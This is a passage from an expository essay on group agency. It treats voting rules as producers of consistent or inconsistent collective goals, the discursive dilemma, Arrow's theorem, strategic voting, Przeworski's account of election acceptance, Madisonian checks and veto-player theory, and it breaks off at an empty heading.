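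Under *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting*, citizens report their utility functions, and the rule chooses the level with the highest total utility. Here the total is 18q − 3q², which is highest at q = 3. Because citizens could exaggerate to pull the result their way, the rule includes payments. In the standard version, each citizen pays an amount equal to the utility the others lose because that citizen takes part.

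Without the third citizen, the other two would do best at a level of 2, with a total utility of 8. At level 3 their total is only 6, so he pays the difference of 2. His own utility at that level is 21, which leaves him with 19 after the payment. If he falsely reported a = 16, the rule would choose a level of 4, the others' total would fall to 0, and he would pay 8. His utility before payment would rise to 24, but he would be left with 16, which is 3 less than he gets by reporting truthfully.

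*Median voting* chooses the middle of the three favourite levels, which is also 3. Under a *random dictator*, the country picks one citizen by lot and adopts that person's favourite, so the result is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 5.

Suppose the third citizen's a really rises to 16, perhaps because he has bought a factory. His favourite level becomes 8. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, total utility becomes 24q − 3q² and the country's choice moves from 3 to 4. The median stays at 3. Under random dictatorship, the choice is now 1, 3 or 8.

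An observer can treat the first two countries as single agents. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves country acts as if it wanted to maximise the sum of its citizens' utilities. The median country acts as if it had the middle citizen's goals, so the factory doesn't change its choice. The third country's average choice also moves from 3 to 4, but it never chooses 4. It may pollute at a level of 1 this year and 8 the next without any change in its citizens, their circumstances or the rule, so no single utility function of this kind predicts its choices.

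In this example all three rules are incentive-compatible, meaning that each citizen does best by reporting honestly. A citizen can't shift the median in their favor by exaggerating, and a citizen chosen by lot as dictator gets exactly what they ask for. So the third country fails because its rule does not produce a stable goal, not because its citizens cheat.

### Five countries and a thousand voters

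Jørgensen and colleagues tested the same rules in a computer simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens. The smallest country had 99 citizens and the largest 412. Each citizen wanted only to maximise their own utility,

aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is pollution in the citizen's own country and Q is the world total. A citizen gains from domestic pollution up to a point and loses from pollution everywhere. The researchers then changed citizens' preferences by lowering a, as a tax or a campaign might. The outcome of the votes was a *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice.

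The simple model contained just five players, the countries. Each had a utility function of the same form, Aq − Bq² − DQ², with capital letters for the country's own values. From this one can derive how much a country pollutes:

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q

The researchers estimated D/B, a country's sensitivity to world pollution, from cases in which only foreigners' preferences had changed. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 random interventions to estimate A/B for each country from changes in the citizens' preferences. They tested the model on another 500 interventions not used in training. Their baseline forecast always predicted the original pollution levels.

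| Voting rule | Reduction in error | Average error of the baseline | Average error of the one-agent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | 88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | −9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

The errors are sums over the five countries. Treating a country of self-interested voters as one agent removed most of the error under the first two rules, but under a random dictator it did 9.3% worse than ignoring the interventions.

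These percentages are not equally good evidence. For Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, algebra alone shows that the one-agent model is exactly right, because adding up utility functions of this form gives another of the same form. The remaining error comes from imperfect training, not from disagreement among the voters. The median has no such guarantee. Citizens differ in how much world pollution harms them, so a change abroad can make a different person the middle voter, with somewhat different goals.

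No model that has to predict one definite level can succeed under the random dictator, because nobody can know whom the lot will choose. Even the baseline, which here predicted the average result over many draws, was off by more than 4.6. The one-agent model did worse than the baseline, even though the researchers supplied each country's average sensitivity to world pollution instead of estimating it. This was probably in part because the network fitted chance features of particular draws as if they were patterns.

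The success with median voting is weaker evidence of agency than the 88.6% figure makes it seem, because the model is very flexible. For any five levels of pollution, rearranging the formula for q gives five values of A/B that produce them exactly. The network sets all five values and can use the preferences of all 1,000 citizens, so in principle it could imitate almost any rule that turns preferences into pollution without a lottery. A stricter test would let each country's A/B depend only on its own citizens, since an agent's goals should not change just because foreigners want something else. The model would then have to predict how the country reacts to changes abroad.

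### Voters simpler than real ones

Jørgensen and colleagues offer the simulation as a proof of concept and say they preferred simplicity to realism. They set the ranges of the citizens' preferences by hand and call Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting unrealistic. The model has no parties, campaigns or officials, and nobody rejects the result. Its citizens have different interests but follow the rules, so it provides no evidence about sabotage or coups.

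Several of the test's assumptions could fail in a real country. The researchers chose the form of the countries' utility functions in advance, and they acknowledge that a voting rule may not produce behaviour that fits this form. They also assumed that interventions change how much a country wants to pollute but not its sensitivity to world pollution. This holds for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, but whether it holds for other rules is an empirical question. The test also compares equilibria, the points at which everyone has finished adjusting. Parties that keep responding to each other's strategies may cycle without reaching an equilibrium, and so can AI systems that learn at the same time.

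If country A passes the test, an observer can use the one-agent model to estimate how it would react to a policy adopted by country B, without simulating every voter or knowing much about them. Agency may also come in degrees on this approach. According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025), Matt MacDermott and colleagues treat a single decision-maker's goal-directedness as a matter of degree, which depends on how well a utility function predicts what the decision-maker does. The reductions in error give a similar measure for the five countries.

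Accurate predictions don't show what goes on inside the group. List could accept all the simulation's results and still ask whether the countries have anything that functions as a belief. The test also doesn't measure how the whole treats its parts. A country with one permanent dictator would pass easily, even if 999 citizens were miserable, because its choices would follow one person's utility function. Kulveit sees a similar difference within individual people. Some seem to have an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motivations, whereas he tries to reach arrangements in which his various desires trust the whole. He would like a theory that could express whether a whole is kind to its parts, which a purely behavioural test can't do.

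The voters in these examples also have an unusually easy task, because they choose a single number and each has one favourite level. A parliament decides many connected questions, such as what to tax, what to build and how much to borrow, and its majorities can contradict one another.

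## How voting turns disagreement into one consistent position

Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder owes a customer damages. The law requires him to pay if they had a valid contract and he did not do what it required. Judge A thinks both conditions hold. Judge B thinks the contract is valid but that the builder did everything it required. Judge C thinks the builder left the work unfinished but that the contract is invalid.

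| | The contract is valid | The builder did not do what it required | The builder must pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each judge is consistent, a court that adopted all three majority views would contradict itself. It would hold that the builder broke a valid contract, that anyone who does so must pay, and that he need not pay. Pettit calls this problem the *discursive dilemma*. It can arise without hostility, even when the three judges are close friends who have shared all their evidence.

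### List and Pettit's theorem

In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. The philosopher Lars Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, quotes the four conditions that they showed to be incompatible when a group votes on logically connected propositions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every combination of opinions, provided that each member's own opinions are complete and consistent.
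- *Collective rationality*: the group takes a position on every proposition and never contradicts itself.
- *Anonymity*: every member's opinions have equal weight.
- *Systematicity*: the group's view of a proposition depends only on what the members think of that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

The court example shows why they conflict. Under anonymity and systematicity, the court's position on a statement depends only on how many judges accept it, so the rule must treat statements with equal support alike. Three statements have two supporters each: "the contract is valid", "the builder did not do what it required" and "the builder need not pay". If the rule accepts all three, the court contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, the court must accept their opposites, because it has to take a position on every statement. It then holds that the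 contract is invalid, that the builder did what it required, and that he must pay, which is also a contradiction.

### What each escape costs

A group can avoid the contradiction only by giving up one of the conditions. It could drop the part of collective rationality that requires a view on every proposition. If members vote on k propositions, requiring a majority of more than (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. With three propositions, fewer than a third of the members reject each view that passes, so at least one member accepts all of them. Since that member is consistent, the group is too. But a court of three would need unanimity, and these judges are not unanimous on any proposition. List and Pettit dismiss this solution because the group would often have no view at all.

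A group that gives up universal domain relies on its members' opinions falling into a convenient pattern. Majority views are consistent if the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The group's views are then those of the person in the middle. These judges can't form such a line, because each of them is alone on one question and would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends. List and Pettit see no good reason to expect such alignment, even among experts who have discussed a question at length.

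A group that gives up anonymity could weight a chief judge's opinions more heavily than those of other members. List and Pettit object that this is undemocratic and wastes what the other members know.

They prefer to give up systematicity, which allows the group to treat some propositions differently from others. Under the *premise-based procedure*, the judges vote only on the two premises and the court accepts whatever follows. It finds the contract valid and broken, so the builder must pay, although two of the three judges think he should not. Under the *conclusion-based procedure*, the judges vote on the verdict and the builder wins, but the court can't say whether he won because the contract was invalid or because he kept to it. A third procedure picks the consistent position that conflicts with the fewest of the judges' individual opinions. Moen says this procedure also accepts the conclusion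 in such cases. But by a simple count, A's, B's and C's positions tie in this court at four disagreements each, so the procedure would need a further rule to break the tie.

In a more extreme example from Pettit, damages also require that the customer suffered a loss, and each judge denies a different one of the three conditions. Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the premise-based court orders the builder to pay, even though all three judges think he owes nothing.

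### A view that most members reject

List and Pettit take such results as evidence that the court is an agent distinct from its members. Two courts whose judges hold identical opinions can reach opposite verdicts if one votes on premises and the other on conclusions, so the judges' views alone don't determine the court's view. List and Pettit describe this as a "surprising degree of autonomy". They compare a group's members to neurons. A person's behaviour can form an intelligible pattern even though the neurons behind it vary, and they think a group's behaviour can do the same.

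The premise-based procedure also partly meets Rovane's demand for rational unity, since a court that votes on premises can tell the builder why he must pay. The judges don't have to aim at this unity, because the procedure derives the verdict from their votes. But this is only the last step of the reasoning, and nobody has to weigh B's doubts about the breach against A's evidence for it.

A conclusion that no member holds is, by itself, weak evidence of a mind. A spreadsheet can add three people's figures and show a total that none of them expected. The court is a better candidate for agency than the spreadsheet because it also enforces its verdicts and applies its findings in later cases.

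Whether a view belongs to the group matters when people want to assign blame. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the operating company, but nobody was found legally responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List argues that an organised group can be responsible over and above its members, but only if it qualifies as an agent that can make moral judgments. He concedes that the shortfall in individual blame doesn't prove group responsibility, since in some disasters nobody may have done wrong.

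### Cycles among three factions

Preferences can fail in the same way as judgments. Suppose three equally large factions in a parliament must decide how to spend a surplus:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faction 1 | Schools | Army | Debt |
| Faction 2 | Army | Debt | Schools |
| Faction 3 | Debt | Schools | Army |

Factions 1 and 3 prefer schools to the army. Factions 1 and 2 prefer the army to paying off debt, and factions 2 and 3 prefer paying off debt to schools. The majority's preferences therefore form a loop, which economists call a *Condorcet cycle* after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it. Whatever the parliament chooses, two-thirds of its members prefer one of the other options.

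An agent with such cyclic preferences is easy to exploit. It would pay a little to exchange the army for schools, a little more to exchange schools for debt relief, and more again to exchange debt relief for the army. It would then have the army again, but less money. In practice, a parliament may stop after two votes. The winner then depends on which options it compared first, and therefore on who controls the agenda.

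Kenneth Arrow, an economist, proved in 1951 that changing the voting rule can't solve the problem in general. His theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group. No such rule can always produce a complete ranking without cycles, whatever the members' rankings, and also meet these conditions:

- if everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group;
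- the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*);
- no single member's preferences always prevail.

A group that gives up independence can use the *Borda count*, in which each faction gives its first choice two points, its second choice one and its third choice none. The three options in the table then tie at three points each. If faction 1 moves debt relief above the army but keeps schools first, debt relief rises to four points and wins, while schools stay at three. No faction has changed how it ranks schools against debt relief, but the group has gone from a tie between them to preferring debt relief. The rule also gives faction 1 a reason to lie. If its true second choice is debt relief, it can turn defeat for schools into a tie by claiming to prefer the army to debt relief.

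The citizens who voted on pollution avoided cycles because their options lay on a line and each citizen preferred levels closer to their favourite. Median voting can use this pattern, while Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting uses information about how strongly people care, which rankings leave out. Many disputes in a parliament have neither the pattern nor this information.

*Collective Agency and Positive Political Theory* (2024) reports that positive political theorists, who explain politics through individuals' choices, typically infer from these results that groups are not rational decision-makers. The philosophers List and Pettit instead infer that explanations of group behaviour must include group agents. The theorems alone support neither conclusion. They show that no rule of a certain kind guarantees consistency for every set of opinions, but not how often real groups achieve it or how.

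### A judge who cares only about the verdict

Under the premise-based procedure, a voter can sometimes change the outcome by voting against his own belief. Suppose B wants the builder to win, doesn't care what the court says about the contract, and knows how the others will vote. If B votes honestly, the builder must pay. So B votes that the contract is invalid, although he believes it is valid. Only A then votes that it is valid, and the builder wins.

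Franz Dietrich and List call preferences like B's *outcome-oriented*, because he cares about the conclusion. A judge with *reason-oriented* preferences cares more about what the court says on the premises. A vote on the verdict alone would remove B's incentive to lie, but it would give reason-oriented judges an incentive to do so. If B and C were reason-oriented, they might vote that the builder must pay, because that verdict would commit the court to the premise each accepts.

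The builder wins under either procedure if B and C both care about the verdict, and loses under either if both care about the premises. Moen infers that the outcome depends on what the members want, and that the procedure, which List and Pettit treat as a kind of group mind, makes no difference. He concludes that group agency is *redundant*, meaning that it adds nothing to an explanation in terms of the members.

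His claim fails when members care about different things. Suppose B cares only about the verdict, and C cares only about the court finding that the builder left work unfinished. In a vote on the premises, B votes that the contract is invalid, and the builder wins. In a vote on the verdict, C votes with A to make the builder pay, because a verdict for the builder might lead the court to drop the finding C wants. The judges have the same beliefs and aims in both cases, but the procedure changes the result. Such differences in motive are surely common in groups whose members are rivals.

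The court is still consistent after B's lie, because its new positions, that the contract is invalid and that the builder need not pay, are compatible. Most judges also get the verdict they favour. If judges may vote as they like, B hasn't broken any voting rule either. But his lie has distorted the court's view of the world, much as the team that hid a fault report distorted its company's.

### When lies become the group's beliefs

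Moen, in *Redundant Group Agency*, builds a further objection on this kind of damage:

1. An observer who takes the intentional stance towards a group expects it to believe what the evidence supports.
2. The group depends on its members for evidence. List and Pettit call them its "eyes and ears".
3. Members sometimes gain by reporting something they know to be false.
4. The group may then reject an obvious truth, and nothing in its surroundings explains the mistake.
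5. The observer can explain the mistake only by looking at the members, so treating the group as an agent no longer helps.

One of his examples is a political party with three members, A, B and C. The party should support cuts in greenhouse gas emissions if three things are true: emissions cause global warming, cuts will not harm the economy, and cuts will not intolerably restrict liberty. Everyone accepts the first premise, but B denies the second and C denies the third. If they voted honestly, a majority would approve each premise and commit the party to a policy that B and C oppose. To prevent this, B and C vote against all three premises. The party now "believes" that emissions don't cause global warming, although all its members believe they do.

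Dennett allows agents to make mistakes, but he expects an observer to have some special explanation for the mistakes, for instance that the relevant facts were hard to get. Moen says no such explanation is available here, because the members have the facts and withhold them.

The example shows that a group can adopt such a belief, but B and C didn't need to deny global warming. B could have defeated the policy by falsely denying only the premise about liberty, which is much more open to dispute. Moen's explanation is that members who are unsure how others will vote may tell extra lies as insurance. In a simpler version of the case, honest votes would have defeated the policy, and B and C deny global warming only as a precaution, in case someone changes their mind or has lied. The group's false belief therefore depends on lies doing the members who tell them little harm, as well as being useful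 to them.

An observer may also be able to predict the party's mistaken denial of global warming without knowing its members, for example if it has opposed every environmental law for ten years. If the party then moves its headquarters away from a coast threatened by rising seas, the observer might even decide that the denial is a tactic rather than a sincere belief. Behaviour like this would be a good reason to suppose that a group's judgments differ from its sincere beliefs, although Moen objects that no such reason exists.

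The objection is more serious when the lies change from case to case. B may call a type of contract invalid when a builder he favours would lose, and valid a week later when a builder he dislikes would. Nobody can then predict the court's next judgment from its past ones without knowing who B's friends are. In Jørgensen and colleagues' test, changing the builder changes the verdict even though it doesn't change anything the court is supposed to care about, so a one-agent model that gives the court the goal of applying contract law will fail.

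Moen anticipates the reply that individuals deceive themselves too. His example is Linda, who denies global warming because she doesn't want to consume less. He argues that her case differs from the party's because she contains no smaller agents who know the truth and conceal it from her. Kulveit, who treats people's desires as possible parts with interests of their own, might dispute this. But even if Moen is right about Linda, her evidence was no harder to obtain than the party's, and an observer can still understand her mistake by considering what she wants. That makes it harder to insist that only a misleading environment can explain an agent's errors. Moen can still plausibly claim that the intentional stance is less reliable for groups, because they have a source of error that individuals lack. He doesn't claim that it never works for them.

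### Incentives for honesty

List and Pettit discussed strategic voting in their 2011 book, years before Moen's papers. They accept that a group agent must cope with members who are themselves rational agents, and they look for incentive-compatible procedures.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that if a vote has at least three possible outcomes and voters may have any preferences, every rule that isn't dictatorial can sometimes reward a false vote. Dietrich and List extended this result to judgments on connected propositions. They also distinguish between whether a lie could change the result and whether the actual members have a reason to lie. If a member could change the verdict by lying but prefers to report honestly, that member won't manipulate the procedure.

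The book's first remedy is to fit the procedure to what the members care about. If every judge cares only about the verdict, they should vote on the verdict, and if every judge cares about the premises, they should vote on those. In either case, the judges will vote honestly. But this doesn't work in general for a court in which B and C care about different things. Moen adds that even where the remedy works, the members' preferences still determine the result.

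The second remedy is to change what members care about. List and Pettit suggest an ethos in which people admire honest votes and disapprove of strategic ones, though they admit it is hard to see how to create one. Moen replies that this would work only if members knew one another's real opinions, wanted each other's approval, and gave that approval for honesty. The third condition is doubtful in his climate example, because two of the three members want the result that the lies produce. It is even more doubtful between rival parties, whose supporters may approve of a lie that helps their side.

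Pettit also favours discussion after an inconsistent vote, so that members can see the problem and vote again. List and Pettit describe members who do this as parts of a group mind that reflects on its own views. Moen sees only individuals bargaining over which result they can accept. Both descriptions can fit the same meeting, but adversaries will often see it more as Moen does.

Pettit (2014) argued that if treating a group as an agent succeeds, its agency is not a fiction. Moen replies in *Groups as fictional agents* (2023) that success isn't enough, because we should not ascribe a mind to a group if its members' minds explain the same behaviour. List and Pettit also accept this principle of parsimony. Talk of a group's beliefs may still be a useful fiction, as when theorists of international relations model states as single agents. Moen's reply is persuasive for a committee of three whose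 opinions are known, but less so for a state with millions of voters. Nobody could collect the information needed to explain the state's behaviour by its members' minds, and Dennett's standard depends on what an observer can predict in practice.

### How many liars a procedure can survive

The premise-based procedure produces consistent views even if every member votes dishonestly, because it derives the conclusion from whichever premises win. Honesty affects whether those premises are true, and how much honesty the group needs depends on the margin of each vote.

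In the court, two of the three judges believed the contract was valid, so one lie was enough to reverse the result. In an assembly of 101 members where 70 believe a true premise and 31 don't, 19 believers could vote against it and it would still pass by 51 to 50, but a twentieth would defeat it. Only believers who dislike what follows from the premise have a reason to lie, so a group can tolerate many members who want each other to lose as long as few of them are in that position on any one question.

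Repeated decisions can also discourage lying. If the court treats its ruling on this type of contract as a precedent, B's false vote may hurt him in a later case in which he wants such a contract to be valid. This deters only members who expect to need the true premise later, and if a member lies anyway, the precedent makes the damage worse.

Large numbers give less protection when members vote in blocs. Twenty separate legislators might each hesitate to deny something they know to be true, or not realise that their votes would be decisive, but a party leader who controls all twenty votes has to decide only once to deny it.

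## States whose parties and branches oppose each other

Most legislatures consist of rival blocs whose leaders control many votes. States can still act because they turn the rivalry into a contest for offices. In a two-party state, the parties compete to choose the prime minister and the finance minister. Whoever holds these offices can make decisions that bind everyone, including people who voted for the other party. A permanent administration of civil servants, judges and soldiers carries out their decisions, and the losing party waits for the next election.

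A state can keep repaying a loan after the opposing party takes power, even if the two parties' finance ministers never help each other. Treasury clerks continue to pay the interest. The new minister may have campaigned against the loan, but he will probably want to borrow too, and lenders charge more to a state that has defaulted.

Officials can delay a policy they dislike, but a state with competing parties is most vulnerable when the losers of an election have to accept the result. The losers may have money, millions of supporters and friends in the army, so their willingness to wait for the next election needs an explanation.

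### Why losers accept defeat

The political scientist Adam Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), explains why losers accept election results without assuming that they share a goal with the winners. He also doubts that they obey out of duty, and says he knows of no evidence that taking part in a vote makes people comply with its result. To isolate the incentive to comply, he imagines a country that chooses its government by tossing a coin. The winners take office and a larger share of what the state distributes, and must toss the coin again when their term ends. The losers could gain something now by rebelling, but they do better by waiting if they have a good enough chance of winning later and winning is worth enough.

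Suppose each term of government is worth 100 units in jobs, contracts and favourable laws. The winner gets 70 and the loser 30. Both parties care about the future, but value each term at 90% of the one before it. A party that revolts has an even chance of taking all 100 units in this term and every later one, which would be worth 1,000 in total, and otherwise gets nothing. Revolt is therefore worth 500, minus the cost of fighting. A party that has just lost an election faces these choices:

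| Chance of winning each later election | Value of accepting defeat | Value of revolt before costs | Accepts defeat if fighting costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 480 | 500 | 20 |
| 20% | 372 | 500 | 128 |
| 0% | 300 | 500 | 200 |

With an even chance at every later election, the party expects 50 units per future term, as much as it could expect from an even fight. By accepting defeat it gives up only 20 units, the difference between 50 and the 30 it gets this term, so even a war with fairly small losses isn't worth fighting. The winner has a similar choice when its term ends. If it has to give up office, it is in the loser's position, and it does better to hand over power than to provoke a war that would lose it more than 20 units.

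The regional party that wants independence is in the bottom row because it can never win a national election. It may still obey because war would be ruinous or because it would probably lose. If its chance of victory were 10%, revolt would be worth only 100 before costs, compared with 300 for staying. So the calculation applies both to parties that hope to win elections and to parties too weak to rebel, but only the first kind has a reason to prefer elections to a war with even odds.

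If rivals knew how a war between them would end, they could divide the 100 units to match and skip the voting. Przeworski argues that they hold elections because no agreement could cover every situation. Somebody must decide what it leaves open, and a permanent ruler could use that power to weaken the other side until the agreement was worthless. The rivals therefore settle what they can in a constitution and take turns deciding the rest.

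Przeworski thinks that an election, unlike a coin toss, shows each side roughly how many people would resist it, which discourages losers from revolting and winners from taking too much. He concedes that the vote count is a poor predictor of how a war would go once fighting depends on professional soldiers and advanced weapons. Even then, if a government cancels a regular election, all its opponents learn at the same moment that it has broken the rules, which makes it easier for them to resist together.

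The historical evidence Przeworski cites partly fits this account. Democracies with an income per person below $1,000 (in 1985 dollars, adjusted for prices) had an expected lifespan of about eight years, and those between $1,001 and $2,000 about eighteen. No democracy had fallen with an income above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1976. Democracies were also more likely to fall when one party held over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature, as one would expect if losers need a real chance of winning. But these are correlations from the twentieth century, and wealthy countries differ from poor ones in many ways besides how much people would lose in a revolt.

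Values may matter too. In *Professor Przeworski*, an interview published by the European Center for Populism Studies, Przeworski describes being able to choose one's rulers as a value that people hold strongly. A party that rebels will lose some of the supporters who hold that value, so it can restrain even leaders who don't share it.

### Branches that check each other

In Przeworski's account, parties that lose an election have to wait for office, but the United States constitution divides power among several offices, so a party that loses one may already hold another. James Madison defended this division of power in *The Federalist 51* (1788), one of a series of newspaper essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the constitution.

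Madison wanted to stop any one branch of government from absorbing the others. Written limits had proved inadequate, so he proposed to rely on the officeholders' own motives, writing that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Each branch should have "a will of its own", with as little say as possible in who staffs the other branches and no power over their pay. Each should also have legal means to resist the others. A president who cares only about his own power will then veto a law that would reduce it, and so protect the constitution without meaning to.

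Madison expected the legislature to dominate the other branches, so he wanted to divide it into two chambers chosen in different ways. He doubted that an absolute veto would protect the weaker executive, because a president might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He also made an exception for judges, whom other branches could choose for their expertise, because judges who hold office permanently soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them.

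Madison applied the same reasoning to society. In a small republic, one faction can easily form a majority and oppress the rest. A large republic contains so many interests and religious sects that a majority must usually be a coalition, and he thought such a coalition could seldom agree on anything except justice and the general good. He also argued, much as Przeworski does, that even strong factions may come to want a government that protects the weak, because they can't be sure of staying strong.

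Madison offered the design as a protection for liberty. He did not argue that it would make the state decisive, and it can make the state less so. The design also assumes that politicians identify with their branch. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes objected in 2006 that American politicians are loyal mainly to their parties, so Congress checks a president much more eagerly when its majority belongs to the other party. In their view, the competition that matters is between parties, and how much the branches oppose each other depends on who won the last elections.

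### "They" or "it"

When a law needs the votes of hundreds of rivals, it is hard to say what the legislature meant by it. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1992 that Congress is a "they", not an "it", and that "legislative intent" is a contradiction in terms. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, finds that American schools of legal thought that otherwise disagree share the view that a large body like Congress has no real intention about the difficult questions that reach the courts.

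Shepsle's argument relies partly on Arrow's theorem and on majority cycles, like the one in which majorities of three factions prefer schools to the army, the army to debt relief, and debt relief to schools. In practice, legislatures stop such cycles through *agenda control*: a chair, a committee or the government decides which proposals come to a vote and in what order. Suppose the chair allows two votes and a defeated option can't return. If parliament votes first between schools and the army, schools win and then lose to debt relief. If it starts with the army and debt relief, the army wins and then loses to schools. The option introduced last always wins, so the chair can pick the result by choosing the order.

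The factions might anticipate this. If the first vote is between schools and the army, faction 1 knows that schools would win but then lose to debt relief, the option it likes least. So it can vote for the army, even though it prefers schools, and the army will then beat debt relief. This changes which order the chair should choose, but the chair can still get any of the three options, because each wins under one of the orders.

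Agenda control gives the parliament a definite policy, but Shepsle's supporters can fairly question whether that policy is the parliament's own, since two-thirds of the members would have preferred something else and a different chair could have led the same members to a different result. If the chair changes often, the parliament behaves much like the country that picks a dictator by lot. An observer can predict the parliament's choices if the rules and the chair stay the same, but those choices may reflect the chair's preferences more than the members'.

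The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins, in *Lost in Translation* (2005), think Shepsle and others conclude too much from the theorems. They point out that a voting rule might break Arrow's conditions only for preferences nobody expects to see, such as those of a legislature in which every member most wants the policy that will bring them the worst torture imaginable.

Three voters can strictly rank three options in 216 combinations, and only 12 of these, or about 6%, produce a majority cycle. Real preferences are not random, so this figure does not estimate how often cycles occur in any actual parliament. Cycles can arise in far more ways in a legislature with many members and many connected issues.

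Lupia and McCubbins also object that the theorems about endless cycling assume legislators who know the consequences of every option and have unlimited resources for changing the law. In the schools example, any change a majority would support gives each faction in that majority a policy just one place higher in its ranking. If drafting and passing a bill takes more resources than that gain is worth to them, they will leave the current policy in place. The difficulty of changing the law keeps the parliament consistent, but it also preserves whichever policy happened to come first.

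None of this is enough for a judge to work out what an ambiguous law means. *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy* rejects the scepticism and recommends that courts use evidence about Congress's rules and the context of the vote to find the meaning of the decision Congress made, rather than try to imagine what Congress was thinking. This approach fits an account of group agency in which a legislature can decide something without its members agreeing on why. It is less helpful when rivals chose a vague phrase because they could not agree what it should mean, and left the courts to finish the decision.

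### How one rule produces both deadlock and action

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (George Tsebelis, 1995) uses the concept of a *veto player* to analyse both parties and branches. A veto player is a person or group whose consent is necessary to change existing policy. In the United States, the constitution makes the president, the House of Representatives and the Senate veto players. In much of Western Europe, the parties in a governing coalition are veto players. A British government with a parliamentary majority is usually the only veto player.

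Suppose three veto players are deciding how much to spend on defence. The president's ideal level is 2, the House's is 5 and the Senate's is 8, and each prefers levels closer to its ideal. Current spending is 4. The president will accept only a cut, and the House and Senate will accept only an increase, so spending stays at 4. It would also stay at any other level from 2 to 8, because every change would move it away from at least one player's ideal.

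Then a neighbouring country masses troops on the border, and each player wants to spend 3 more than before. Their ideals are now 5, 8 and 11. The president, the House and the Senate all prefer any level between 4 and 6 to the current one, so any of these levels would pass. The players are as far apart as before, and all three must still agree, but they can now act because the current level is below what any of them wants.

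How much the state spends now depends on who writes the proposal. The president would propose 5, his new ideal. The Senate would propose a level just below 6, the most that the president would accept. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) calls the player who can make such a take-it-or-leave-it offer the *agenda setter*. Before the crisis this power made no difference, because no offer could succeed. If the new level is 5 or more, it lies between the new ideals, and the three are deadlocked again until something else changes.

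The result depends on all three players seeing the danger. If the president thought the troops were on a harmless exercise and kept his ideal at 2, he would veto any increase, and spending would stay at 4. The players can act together despite disagreeing about how much to spend, but in this case they don't because they disagree about the facts.

Tsebelis uses *policy stability* to mean the inability to depart much from existing policy. Stability tends to be greater when there are more veto players, when their positions are further apart, and when each is more united internally. It can preserve very different policies. Tsebelis expects several veto players to preserve large budget deficits in a country used to them, such as Italy, and small ones in a country used to those, such as Switzerland. From outside, such a state can look like an agent with steady goals that ignores small changes and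 responds to large ones. But stability may also prevent a response that most of the parts want. Tsebelis argues that coalitions then resign, judges and officials act more independently because no new law can easily overrule them, and the army may replace a paralysed presidential government.

Ganghof (2003), in a review of this research, notes that anyone with a veto can be expected to use it against policies that harm their interests, which makes the theory plausible in its general form. Applying it is harder, because an observer has to find out what the players want without inferring it from what they did. An observer who infers from a deadlock that the players wanted very different things can't then use that difference to explain the deadlock.

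### When the default is not the old policy

In the defence example, spending continues at its old level if nobody agrees. Tsebelis points out that the *default* is what matters. This is the outcome when no proposal passes, and it is usually but not always the existing policy. For much of the US federal budget, the default is close to zero spending, because many agencies must stop work when funding lapses.

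If the players' ideal budgets are 2, 5 and 8 and the default is 0, all three prefer any budget between 0 and 4 to none. Within that range, the president prefers 2 and the others prefer a level just under 4. Each side may hold out, hoping the other will give in first. Veto player theory identifies the agreements that could pass, but it doesn't predict how long the players will fight over which one to adopt.

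The US government shutdown of 2025 was a contest of this kind. The 43-day lapse in funding, from 1 October to 12 November, was the longest in the country's history. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, but they needed 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and most Democrats refused to provide the missing votes without an extension of health insurance subsidies. The government furloughed hundreds of thousands of employees and required others, including air traffic controllers, to work without pay. The shutdown ended after eight members of the Senate Democratic caucus voted to reopen the government without securing the extension.

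The shutdown damaged the state's capacity to act more in some areas than others. The Treasury went on paying interest on the national debt, the armed forces stayed on duty, and no treaty lapsed. An observer who treated the United States as one agent would have predicted its behaviour towards its lenders quite well, but would have done badly at predicting when its museums would open. It is harder to say whether the Democrats' refusal was competition or sabotage. They used a power that the Senate's rules gave them, but the pressure came from harm to services that both parties wanted to keep.

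In 2011, the Republican House, the Democratic Senate and President Barack Obama had averted a larger threat. They agreed to raise the legal limit on federal borrowing only hours before the government would have defaulted. *Divided Government, Legislative Productivity, and Policy Change in the US and France* (Baumgartner, Brouard and colleagues, 2012) treats the episode as typical, arguing that divided government makes lawmaking slower and more laborious but not impossible. The two cases are also consistent with a simpler pattern, in which rivals tolerate a failure of the government as a whole for as long as they can bear the consequences. But two cases can't establish that pattern, and in 2011 a slightly longer dispute would have ended in default.

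### Laws under divided government

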